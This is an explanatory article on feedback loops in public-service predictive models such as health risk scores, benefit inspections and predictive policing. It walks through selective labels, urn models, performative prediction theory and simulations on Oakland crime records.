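# Feedback loops in public-service AI: how systems retrain on data they have shaped, and how they are monitored

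## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own decisions

Public bodies use predictive models to help decide whom to inspect, where to send patrols and which patients to call in for a check. Most are scoring models, software that takes recorded facts about a person or place and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely some event is. An official acts on the number or ignores it, and the agency records the result. Analysts eventually use those records to build the next version of the model. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data that analysts later use to train it or its successor.

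Performativity is the general name for a prediction's influence on the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the idea matters a great deal in economics and finance, while machine learning developed without it, assuming that the patterns in the data don't change. That assumption suits a weather forecast, which has no effect on the rain, but it works less well for a prediction about a restaurant's hygiene if the prediction leads to an inspection.

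### One turn of the cycle

Scotland's health service has a score called SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which Public Health Scotland calculates from routine electronic health records. The score runs from 1 to 99 and, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, estimates a person's probability of an emergency hospital admission in the following year.

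To build such a score, analysts start with old records. Each one describes a patient at some past date and includes a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which here is whether the patient had an emergency admission within the following year. Training means adjusting a formula until its estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The analysts then apply the formula to current patients, whose outcomes are not yet known. A general practitioner (GP) who sees a high score might review the patient's medicines or arrange a visit. The health service records whether the patient has an emergency admission during the year. That new record, which includes the effect of any difference the GP made, can then serve as training data. The loop closes when the model is retrained, which means fitting it again on newer data and putting the new version into use.

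Retraining a model, which changes its formula, is easily confused with recalculating its scores. Public Health Scotland recalculates SPARRA scores every month, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes. Each monthly run applies the existing formula to new data, and the formula itself changes far less often.

Models that change after deployment do so in several ways. Some learn continuously, adjusting themselves as data arrive. These were still the exception in health care when *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) described a field that relied mainly on fixed models with periodic updates. One American family of surgical risk models, for instance, gets an update twice a year. In other cases, an agency replaces a model with a new one. SPARRA's developers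 built its fourth version to improve on scores that Scotland had already deployed, using the 2013–18 records of about 4.8 million Scottish residents, as *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) describes. If GPs acted on an earlier score during those years, the results of their actions are in the new version's training data.

A continuous learner, a periodically retrained model and a new replacement can all create a feedback loop. The continuous learner will usually do so soonest, although even it is delayed when a label takes a year to arrive. The loop is perhaps easiest to miss with a replacement, because the new model may share no code with the old one and its builders may have no record of who acted on the old scores.

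The strength of the influence also varies. *Ethical considerations* contrasts SPARRA, whose score is one small factor among many that a doctor and patient weigh, with the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the paper, a response to a sepsis score in intensive care might come in under 15 minutes and save a life. A model that influences treatment this strongly also has a larger effect on its own future data.

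### Records that exist only where someone looked

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. The agency can carry out 100 inspections and, for historical reasons, starts with 60 in group A and 40 in group B. On average, its inspectors find 6 errors in A and 4 in B.

Suppose a model now measures risk by the number of errors found. If the agency divides the next 100 inspections in proportion to past findings, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The inspectors again find 6 errors in A and 4 in B, so the split continues indefinitely, even though both groups have the same error rate. If the agency instead inspects only the top group, all 100 inspections go to A. The inspectors find 10 errors there and none in B, because nobody inspected it, and from then on all new errors in the files come from A. These figures are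 averages. Real counts fluctuate, and urn models are used to analyse that fluctuation.

Dividing findings by inspections removes the apparent difference between the groups, since six out of 60 and four out of 40 are both 10%. This correction works only if inspectors picked claims at random within each group. If they picked suspicious-looking claims in A and random ones in B, the two rates measure different things. Under the top-group rule, B has no new inspections, so its new rate is undefined.

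Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for the cases that someone chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same structure in laboratory testing, child welfare assessment, student placement, policing and financial auditing. The problem hampers evaluation as well as training because, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) observes, the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

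The notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the trap easy to see. Write Y* for the true outcome and let Z be 1 if someone examined the case and 0 if not. The recorded label is then

Y = Z × Y*

If nobody inspects an erroneous claim, it has Y = 0, just as a correct claim does. In the benefits example, an analyst who treated every zero as a correct claim would estimate the error rate at 0.6% in group A and 0.4% in group B. Both estimates are far below the true rate of 10% in both groups, and they make A look 50% riskier than B.

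Recovering Y* from Y requires assumptions, and the 2026 paper gets definite answers under two. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice to examine is unrelated to the true outcome. The second, known as overlap, is that every kind of case has some real chance of being examined. If a judge notices something in the courtroom that never reaches the file, the first assumption fails, and the paper then offers only a range of possible answers, for certain ways of scoring errors.

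De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail even when the records contain everything the officials saw. The usual correction gives extra weight to examined cases that resemble the unexamined ones, but if officials always turn down a certain kind of case, there are no examined cases of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that when experts reliably agree about a type of case, their agreement can help fill in the missing labels. This is sensible when the experts are right, but any error they share will carry over into the filled-in labels.

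### Outcomes that the response changes

In the benefits example, most labels are missing. Hospitals often have a label for every patient, but the response to the score has altered those labels.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as high-risk, each with a 40% chance of an emergency admission without follow-up. Nurses reach 80 of them, and the follow-up halves their risk to 20%. On average, 16 of those 80 patients go into hospital, along with 8 of the 20 they did not reach. The records therefore contain 24 admissions, and a model retrained on them will learn that such patients have a 24% risk.

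The 24% estimate is correct while the nurses keep calling, but it badly understates the need for a call, because the risk without one is still 40%. Suppose the service calls everyone with a score above 30%. The retrained score takes these patients off the list, the calls stop, and 40 of the next 100 go into hospital. Retraining on those records raises the estimate to 40% again and puts the patients back on the list.

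Retraining on data gathered under the old model, without correcting for that model's influence, is called naive updating. Liley and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, accept it in some circumstances. It does no harm if nobody acts on the score. It may also be acceptable if accuracy is the only goal, because under certain conditions repeated naive updates converge on a model that correctly predicts outcomes with its own effects included. Neither exception applies to a score meant to direct help to people.

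*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that an agency has to create an unaffected comparison group on purpose, and that people who had a score but happened to get no treatment are not a substitute. The 20 patients whom the nurses missed would be a poor group to retrain on, because patients who never answer the phone may be sicker than the rest or may have moved away.

Follow-up calls of this kind are interfering interventions, actions that a prediction prompts and that change the outcome later used to judge or retrain the model. Here the calls make the prediction self-defeating, but interfering interventions can also make a prediction self-fulfilling. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but realistic example. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a group of transplant patients with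 severe lung failure. Hospital policy reserves ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients go without it and die. When analysts retrain the model on the new records, its estimate for the group falls to 0%. ECMO technology may by then have improved enough to save some patients in this group, but analysts cannot learn this from the records because no one in the group receives the treatment.

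### Five routes back into the model

The benefits and hospital examples work by different mechanisms, and there are others. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the stage of the process that a decision later affects. They checked the scheme against 27 papers on the subject and found it covered all the cases. The university, inspection-site and policing examples below are theirs.

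| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model at all | A university admits few applicants from one group, and fewer people from that group apply the next year |
| Individual | The person or place itself | Incidents fall at sites that inspectors visit and rise at sites they leave alone |
| Feature | The recorded inputs, while the underlying facts stay the same | A child-welfare visit adds one to the count of past visits, which the score uses as an input |
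| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A follow-up call prevents a hospital admission |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol |

The benefits example is a model loop, and the hospital example is an outcome loop. An outcome loop exists only if somebody reuses the altered outcome, for example to retrain or validate the model. Otherwise, the prediction has affected someone's life but has no effect on later predictions. There is no model loop if every case enters the training data regardless of what the official decided. Pagan and colleagues use "loop" slightly more broadly than many writers do, because they include cases where a decision alters the inputs to a model that nobody retrains.

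Several loops can run at once and have opposing effects on the data. A patrol may lower a street's recorded crime by deterring offences, but also raise it by catching offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. People may also respond strategically. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine a patient who knows that a high readmission score brings extra care and so exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

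Not all feedback loops do damage. In the preprint of their paper, Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a model that decided whether to recommend an item. With a sampling loop, in which users who got no recommendation left, the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. With an outcome loop, in which a recommendation itself made a click more likely, the model's estimates settled about 0.2 away from people's true interest on a scale of 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other. With a feature loop, the model began by underestimating one group's interest, but the clicks that its recommendations generated gradually corrected the error. These results come from one simulated platform with settings that the researchers chose, so they show what each loop can do but not how often it occurs in public agencies.

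### Drift from outside and drift from the model

Models also go out of date for reasons unrelated to their use. Populations age, treatments improve, and clerks change how they record things. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, whether or not the model caused it. Fybish and Susnjak contrast an ageing population, which changes hospital data independently of the model, with a readmission score, which changes the data by prompting preventive care.

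Retraining is the normal remedy for drift with outside causes, because newer records describe the present population better than old ones, and a model fitted to them will be more accurate. But when the model caused the drift, the newer records reflect both the state of the world and the effects of the model's old scores, and retraining builds both into the next version.

A fall in patients' underlying risk can look identical to the effect of the follow-up programme. In the earlier example, the model predicted 40 admissions among the 100 flagged patients, but only 24 occurred. If a new drug has cut the risk to 24% for everyone, even without the programme, retraining is right and the nurses can spend their time on other patients. If the nurses' calls produced the whole improvement, retraining could lead to the withdrawal of the help that worked. The admissions file contains 24 events in both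 cases. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate.

Davis and colleagues tracked a readmission model called LACE+ at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from January 2018 to March 2022. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions followed no clear trend. In the final year, it seemed to fall slightly. Either better care or a loss of accuracy in the model could have caused this, and it was impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

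A second Vanderbilt model, which estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt, had a sharper break in performance because the hospital began applying it to a much broader set of patients. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 high-scoring patients to find one true case. From February 2021, the monthly figure jumped to a median of 136. It was still about 22 among the original kind of patient, so the jump can be explained without a change in people's health or the model's influence on its own data.

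Outside drift and model-caused drift can also happen together, and the totals may then mislead. Suppose the 100 flagged patients grow older and frailer, and their risk without follow-up rises from 40% to 50%, while nurses still reach 80 of them and halve their risk. Twenty of those 80 are admitted to hospital, as are 10 of the other 20. The service records 30 admissions where the old model predicted 40. Retraining on that figure will lower the group's risk score even though its underlying risk has risen.

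## Mathematical models of repeated retraining

One round of retraining moved the flagged patients' score from 40% to 24%, and the next moved it back. Agencies may retrain for many years, and mathematicians have studied where this process ends. In an urn model of police patrols, retraining eventually sends every patrol to one area. In the theory of performative prediction, retraining settles down if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, with a suitable adjustment, it can settle even when that influence is strong. These theorems can all be true because each holds under its own assumptions. They differ mainly in what they assume about the records.

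### The urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police precinct with one officer and two areas. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area, and the number of balls of each colour represents the crimes recorded in that area. Each day the precinct draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area, so an area with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of being visited. If the officer discovers a crime there, the precinct adds another ball of that colour.

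The model's assumptions favor the software. The officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to an area with a 10% crime rate, and has no bias for or against either area. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, A's share of the urn settles at a random value rather than the correct 50%. That value follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of A and B balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 6 A balls and 4 B balls, like the errors that inspectors found in the benefits example, A's long-run share averages 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and B has roughly a one in four chance of ending up with the majority. Early luck has a lasting effect because each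 discovery changes the shares less as the urn fills. The crime rate affects only how quickly the shares settle, since nothing changes on days without a discovery.

The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Let x be A's share of the balls, and let r_A and r_B be the two crime rates. Of the balls that the precinct adds, the expected fraction for A is

x × r_A / (x × r_A + (1 − x) × r_B)

If A has the lower crime rate, this fraction is always below x, so the new balls lower A's share. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and an even split to begin with, A gets 47.6% of the new balls. Once its share has dropped to 47.6%, it gets 45.2% of them. This effect stops only when one colour has taken over. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund to prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100% with probability 1, although the right share would be 11/21, or about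 52%.

The theorem describes only the limit, which the urn can take an extremely long time to approach. On the urn's average path, A's count grows as the 10/11th power of B's count, so B's count must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A balls to B balls halves. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the precinct would have to record about 300,000 crimes before B had two-thirds of the patrols. The old records cause this delay by diluting each new discovery. If the precinct instead divided each round of patrols using only the latest round's discoveries, the ratio of B to A would grow by a factor of 1.1 per round on average. After 24 rounds, B would get about ten visits for every one in A.

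Police also record crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the runaway loop but do not remove it. Suppose discoveries and reports have equal weight and both follow the true crime rates. If those rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, B gets 73% instead of the correct 67%. The error grows as the crime rates move further apart, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. Real reports would probably help less, since people's readiness to call the police varies by area and type of crime.

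### Correcting for how often officers visit

Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of unequal visits by discarding some of the discoveries.

When A's share of the balls is x, the chance that the officer goes to A on a given day and discovers a crime is x × r_A. For B it is (1 − x) × r_B. Now suppose that the precinct keeps a discovery from A with probability 1 − x and a discovery from B with probability x. The chances of adding a ball become

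A: x × r_A × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × r_B × x

Dividing one line by the other cancels the x × (1 − x) in both and leaves the ratio r_A to r_B. New balls now arrive in proportion to crime, whatever the urn contains, so the shares in the urn converge on the true shares of crime. In practice, the precinct can draw a second ball after each discovery and add a new ball only if the second differs in colour from the first.

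For example, suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate but A gets 90% of the visits. In 1,000 visits, officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The precinct keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the 10, or nine from each area.

Survey statisticians solve the same problem with inverse-probability weighting, in which each record counts for 1 divided by the probability of collecting it. Weighted this way, the 90 discoveries in A (90/0.9) and the 10 in B (10/0.1) each come to 100. Ensign and colleagues describe their rule, which discards records instead of weighting them, as a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a weighting method from 1952. Discarding throws away 82 of the 100 discoveries in this example. Weighting uses them all, but each of B's ten records counts tenfold, so two or three chance discoveries there would shift B's estimate by 20 or 30.

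Both methods require the agency to know the probability of each visit. The overlap condition also applies, so every area must have some chance of being visited. The urn meets this condition because areas are drawn at random, but a precinct that always patrols the top-ranked area does not.

The correction also adjusts only for how often officers visit an area. It does not change residents' reports, since those do not depend on patrols. If officers in A stop more people per visit than officers in B, the corrected records will still converge on the wrong rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports no longer reflect true crime.

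### Retraining towards a stable point

The urn model describes two areas and a file of counts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a much more general theory, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. The theory uses θ for a model's parameters, the numbers in its formula that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, links each θ to D(θ), the mix of cases and outcomes that would occur if an agency used that model.

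Training means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss, a measure of how far predictions are from outcomes. Repeated risk minimisation is the same step performed over and over, each time on the data that the previous model generated:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because the model already fits the data generated by its own use better than any other model would.

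Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The theory measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Curvature, γ, describes how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. Smoothness, L, is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

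ε < γ / L

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most ε × d, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most L × ε × d. Given curvature γ, this difference can move the best θ by at most L × ε × d / γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds bring the models about a thousand times closer together, so the agency's choice of starting model makes little difference.

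*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that if any of the conditions fails, retraining may still converge but is no longer guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues construct a counterexample for each condition. In one, the loss has no curvature and the model alternates forever between its two most extreme values, however weak the feedback.

In public services, the condition on sensitivity is probably the hardest to meet, because agencies often act on a cutoff. The health service in the earlier example calls every patient with a score above 30%, so the data change abruptly when the score crosses that line, and no finite ε can bound the change. The example also has no stable point, so if analysts retrain on the latest records each time, the score will keep alternating between 40% and 24%.

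Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the agency choose at random among its past models. This mixture is stable if no single model would have fitted the resulting data better on average. Farina and Perdomo prove that it is nearly stable if the models come from a no-regret procedure, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond to the predictions. Using a mixture also avoids the need to find a single stable model, which under strong feedback can be as hard computationally as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game.

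For many kinds of loss, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret procedure. If the health service did this, its score would go from 40% to 24%, 32%, 29.3%, 32% and 30.4%, approaching 30%, and nurses would make their calls in about five rounds out of eight. This is stable in the mathematical sense, but it is a poor way to run a service. The score would settle at the 30% cutoff, although the patients' risk is 24% with the calls and 40% without them, and whether patients got a call would depend on the round in which they came up.

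### Why a stable model need not be the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use generates. A different model would generate different data and might have a lower loss on that data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it generates.

"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. The model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θ for one type of case and 1/2 − θ for the other. The true probabilities are 1/2 + m + εθ and 1/2 − m − εθ, where m is a difference that exists regardless of the prediction and ε is the strength of a self-fulfilling effect. The stable model has θ = m/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = m/(1 − 2ε).

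If m and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for the likelier type, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model's prediction is further from the actual rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the outcome closer to certainty, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict.

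Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models is at most 2Mε/γ, where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The models are therefore close together when sensitivity (ε) is low and curvature (γ) is high.

Stability and optimality both depend only on prediction error. In the invented transplant example, the retrained model's survival estimate of 0% is stable, because patients do not receive ECMO as a result and all die. It is also optimal, because its error is zero. An agency that checked only whether retraining had settled and whether the predictions were accurate would find nothing wrong.

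### A signal that the model does not influence

Hardt assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. This part is the stable signal, s. Suppose an agency predicts the number of incidents per month at a site, and the average number that its inspectors record is

s + b × (current prediction)

Here b is the strength of the feedback. If a high prediction brings more inspectors and they find more incidents, b is positive and the prediction is self-fulfilling. If the inspectors mostly deter incidents, b is negative and the prediction is self-defeating.

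The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average outcome for that kind of site, so retraining gives

prediction(t+1) = s + b × prediction(t)

Setting the new prediction equal to the old one gives the stable point, s/(1 − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the prediction and that point by b, so retraining converges if b lies between −1 and 1. This agrees with the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, ε < γ/L. For squared error, the curvature γ and smoothness L both equal 2 and the sensitivity ε is |b|, so the condition becomes |b| < 1.

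With a signal of 10 and a starting prediction of zero, different values of b give these results:

| Feedback b | First four retrained predictions | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows faster and faster |

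When b is 0.5, the final prediction of 20 is accurate, because inspectors record 20 incidents. But half of those incidents are recorded only because of the prediction, and an accuracy check cannot reveal this.

For strong feedback, Hardt adds regularisation, a penalty that discourages large predictions. Analysts usually use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it weakens the feedback. If the penalty is k times the squared prediction, the update becomes

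prediction(t+1) = (s + b × prediction(t)) / (1 + k)

With the penalty, retraining converges whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + k. In the terms of the earlier theory, the penalty adds curvature. Suppose the signal is 10 and b is 3. Without a penalty, the predictions grow from 10 to 40 to 130 and keep growing. With k = 6, they settle at 2.5, while predictions for a site with a signal of 20 settle at 5. The model ranks the two sites correctly and gets their ratio right, but its predictions are far too low. When it predicts 2.5 incidents, inspectors record 10 + 3 × 2.5 = 17.5. The agency could use these scores to decide which site to visit next, but not how many inspectors to hire.

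If only the ranking matters, analysts can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's ranking for any positive b, although it is slow when feedback dominates. In Hardt's example of an online platform, clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on an item's quality, and retraining still ends up ranking by quality. At those proportions, each round eventually removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 22 rounds. That is about three weeks for a platform that retrains daily and over two decades for an agency that retrains once a year.

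The ranking result also depends on b being the same for every case. When b varies, each kind of case settles at its own value of s/(1 − b). Suppose districts A and B both have a signal of 10, but b is 0.5 in A, where a higher forecast brings many more inspectors, and 0.2 in B, where it brings only a few. A settles at 20 and B at 12.5. Retraining never closes this gap, because each prediction matches its own district's records. The order can also be wrong, since a district C with a signal of 15 and no feedback settles at 15 and ranks below A. Agencies rarely respond to a score the same way everywhere, so unequal feedback is probably usual in public services.

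### Measuring the feedback from two updates

Under Hardt's assumptions, an agency can work out b from two rounds of retraining, because each round changes the prediction by b times as much as the round before. If the predictions go from 0 to 10 to 15, the changes are 10 and 5, so b is 0.5. The signal is the second prediction minus b times the first, which is 10. From b and the signal, the agency can calculate the stable point of 20 and adopt it immediately. The method also works when retraining diverges. For example, predictions of 0, 10 and 40 give a b of 3. If the agency uses a penalty, it has to multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + k to get b.

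This only works if the signal and the feedback stay constant between the updates. Suppose there is no feedback, but the true number of incidents rises from 10 to 12 because a factory opened nearby. The predictions go from 0 to 10 to 12, and the formula gives b = 0.2. Hardt notes that in a changing environment the ratio no longer isolates the feedback. An agency therefore cannot tell from two updates whether drift came from outside or from its own model.

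### Why the urn runs away and Hardt's recursion settles

When Hardt's recursion converges, the effect of the starting model fades to zero. This is true even if the signal and the feedback keep changing, as long as the feedback stays below a fixed limit. But in the urn with equal crime rates, the starting counts permanently affect the result.

Part of the explanation is that Hardt assumes every kind of case stays in the data, though a model may change how common each kind is by any amount. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the records will still get the right prediction, given enough data, because the analysts can estimate its average separately. In the urn with unequal rates, however, the neglected area's share of visits falls towards zero, and the precinct in effect stops observing it.

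The outcome also depends on the choice of label. The urn counts discoveries without dividing by visits, so the expected number from an area is its crime rate multiplied by its share of the visits, and that share is the model's own prediction. In Hardt's terms, the label consists entirely of feedback and the signal is zero, so retraining has nothing to settle on, and the area with the stronger feedback comes to dominate the visits. Residents' reports add a signal, which keeps the urn away from the extremes, but the feedback still differs between the areas, so the final shares are still wrong. If the precinct recorded discoveries per visit, the label would be the crime rate, b would be zero, and a single round of retraining on enough visits to both areas would give the right answer.

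Missing cases can bias retraining even when a model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which can be read as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. The model has one parameter, so it can raise the score of the rare type only by lowering the score of the common type equally. With records for everyone, the best choice would be to treat both types alike. But if the lender starts with a slight preference for the rare type and lends only to people with a score of zero or more, its repayment records come only from the rare type. They all repay, so retraining raises their score to the model's maximum and lowers the common type's score to the minimum. Further retraining changes nothing, so the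 nine in ten applicants of the common type never get a loan, although they would all repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose making cautious assumptions about applicants the lender rejected. Analysts set a lowest and highest plausible repayment rate for each rejected applicant, based on similar applicants whom earlier models accepted. They then choose the model that performs best if the true rates within those limits are unfavourable. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining then stays within a certain distance of the stable point that full records would give. This distance shrinks as the limits tighten.

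In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer to the full-records result than the alternatives Valdrighi and colleagues tried. One alternative, a doubly robust estimator that combines inverse-probability weights with a model of the outcome, diverged. The researchers suggest that strict cutoffs break its assumptions, much as a top-ranked-area rule would make the urn's correction fail.

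To set the limits in their method, analysts need to know how sharply repayment rates can change with small differences between applicants, which they cannot learn from accepted cases alone. In an additional experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

### Sampling errors that carry over

The convergence theorem and Hardt's recursion, in their simplest forms, assume unlimited data. An agency that retrains on a few thousand records will get slightly wrong parameters, and with feedback the error outlasts the round, because the slightly wrong model affects the next batch of data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how this uncertainty builds up. For a model with one parameter, their result reduces to

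v(t+1) = g² × v(t) + u

Here v is the variance of the estimate, u is the part that comes from the latest sample, and g is how much a small change in one model alters the next. In Hardt's recursion, g is b. If g and u stay constant, v settles at u/(1 − g²). A g of 0.5 makes the variance a third larger than a standard calculation would give. A g of 0.9 makes it more than five times as large, so a correct confidence interval would be over twice as wide as the standard one.

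Gao and colleagues tested their confidence intervals in simulations, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. In a lending market, higher interest rates drove away safer borrowers. In a school setting based on real student data, pupils with low predicted achievement were more likely to get extra support. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of interval contained the stable point.

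| Simulation | Average g | One fit, no retraining | Retrained, inherited error ignored | Retrained, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| School support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |

An interval from a single fit does badly because it describes the next model in the sequence, not the model where retraining ends. Inherited error makes little difference until the feedback is strong. The retrained intervals are deliberately a little wide to allow for how far retraining still has to go, and this makes the effect of inherited error harder to see. Without this allowance, intervals for the current model's parameter in the strong-feedback market contained the true value 88.8% of the time if they ignored inherited error and 94.7% if they included it.

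An agency will not normally know g. Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the current model and comparing the data each one generates. In the strong-feedback market, the estimates were typically within about 0.03 of the true value. Unlike Hardt's comparison of successive updates, this method allows for sampling noise. It should also handle outside drift better, because drift would affect all the versions in a round alike.

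The method requires an extra deployment for every parameter in the model, and a public body would have to justify deliberately altering some people's scores. The intervals for the stable point also require feedback weak enough to satisfy the convergence condition. Every round needs a fresh sample of cases with known outcomes, which an agency lacks if it learns outcomes only for the people it inspects.

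## Simulations with crime records

The urn model represents two areas whose crime rates its designers chose. Other researchers have run police records, or artificial records modelled on them, through forecasting methods like those sold to police forces. They also set the true amount of crime, so they can compare patrols with it, which a police force cannot do. If the patrols drift away from true crime, the researchers have shown that a feedback loop follows from their assumptions, but not how often real police forces meet those assumptions.

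The simulations concern place-based prediction, in which software ranks small areas by predicted crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest US police forces were using or exploring predictive policing. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, say place-based systems are widely used in Europe and China too. Both accounts are more than five years old, so they are a poor guide to current use.

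### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, took the Oakland police's records of drug crime and fed them into an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, had published. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats a crime like a tremor, which makes others nearby more likely for a while. It divides the city into squares, 150 metres across in this study, and forecasts a daily crime rate for each one:

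forecast = μ + the sum, over past recorded crimes in the square, of θ × ω × exp(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. One recorded crime adds a total of θ predicted crimes over all later days. The formula does not use residents' race or income, and PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral. However, the formula does not distinguish between a crime and a record of a crime.

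Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime in Oakland without police data by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Both areas have largely non-white, low-income populations.

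The algorithm then made a forecast for every day of 2011, and Lum and Isaac chose the squares with the highest forecasts to receive extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. The patrols in this run had no effect on the records, so these widely quoted ratios come from the algorithm reproducing a pattern already in the records, not from a feedback loop.

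Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second run. They increased the crimes observed in a square by 20% whenever the algorithm sent police there, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted squares rose further above those for other squares than they had in the first run. The 20% is an assumption about how much more crime officers would find, and the size of the effect depends on it.

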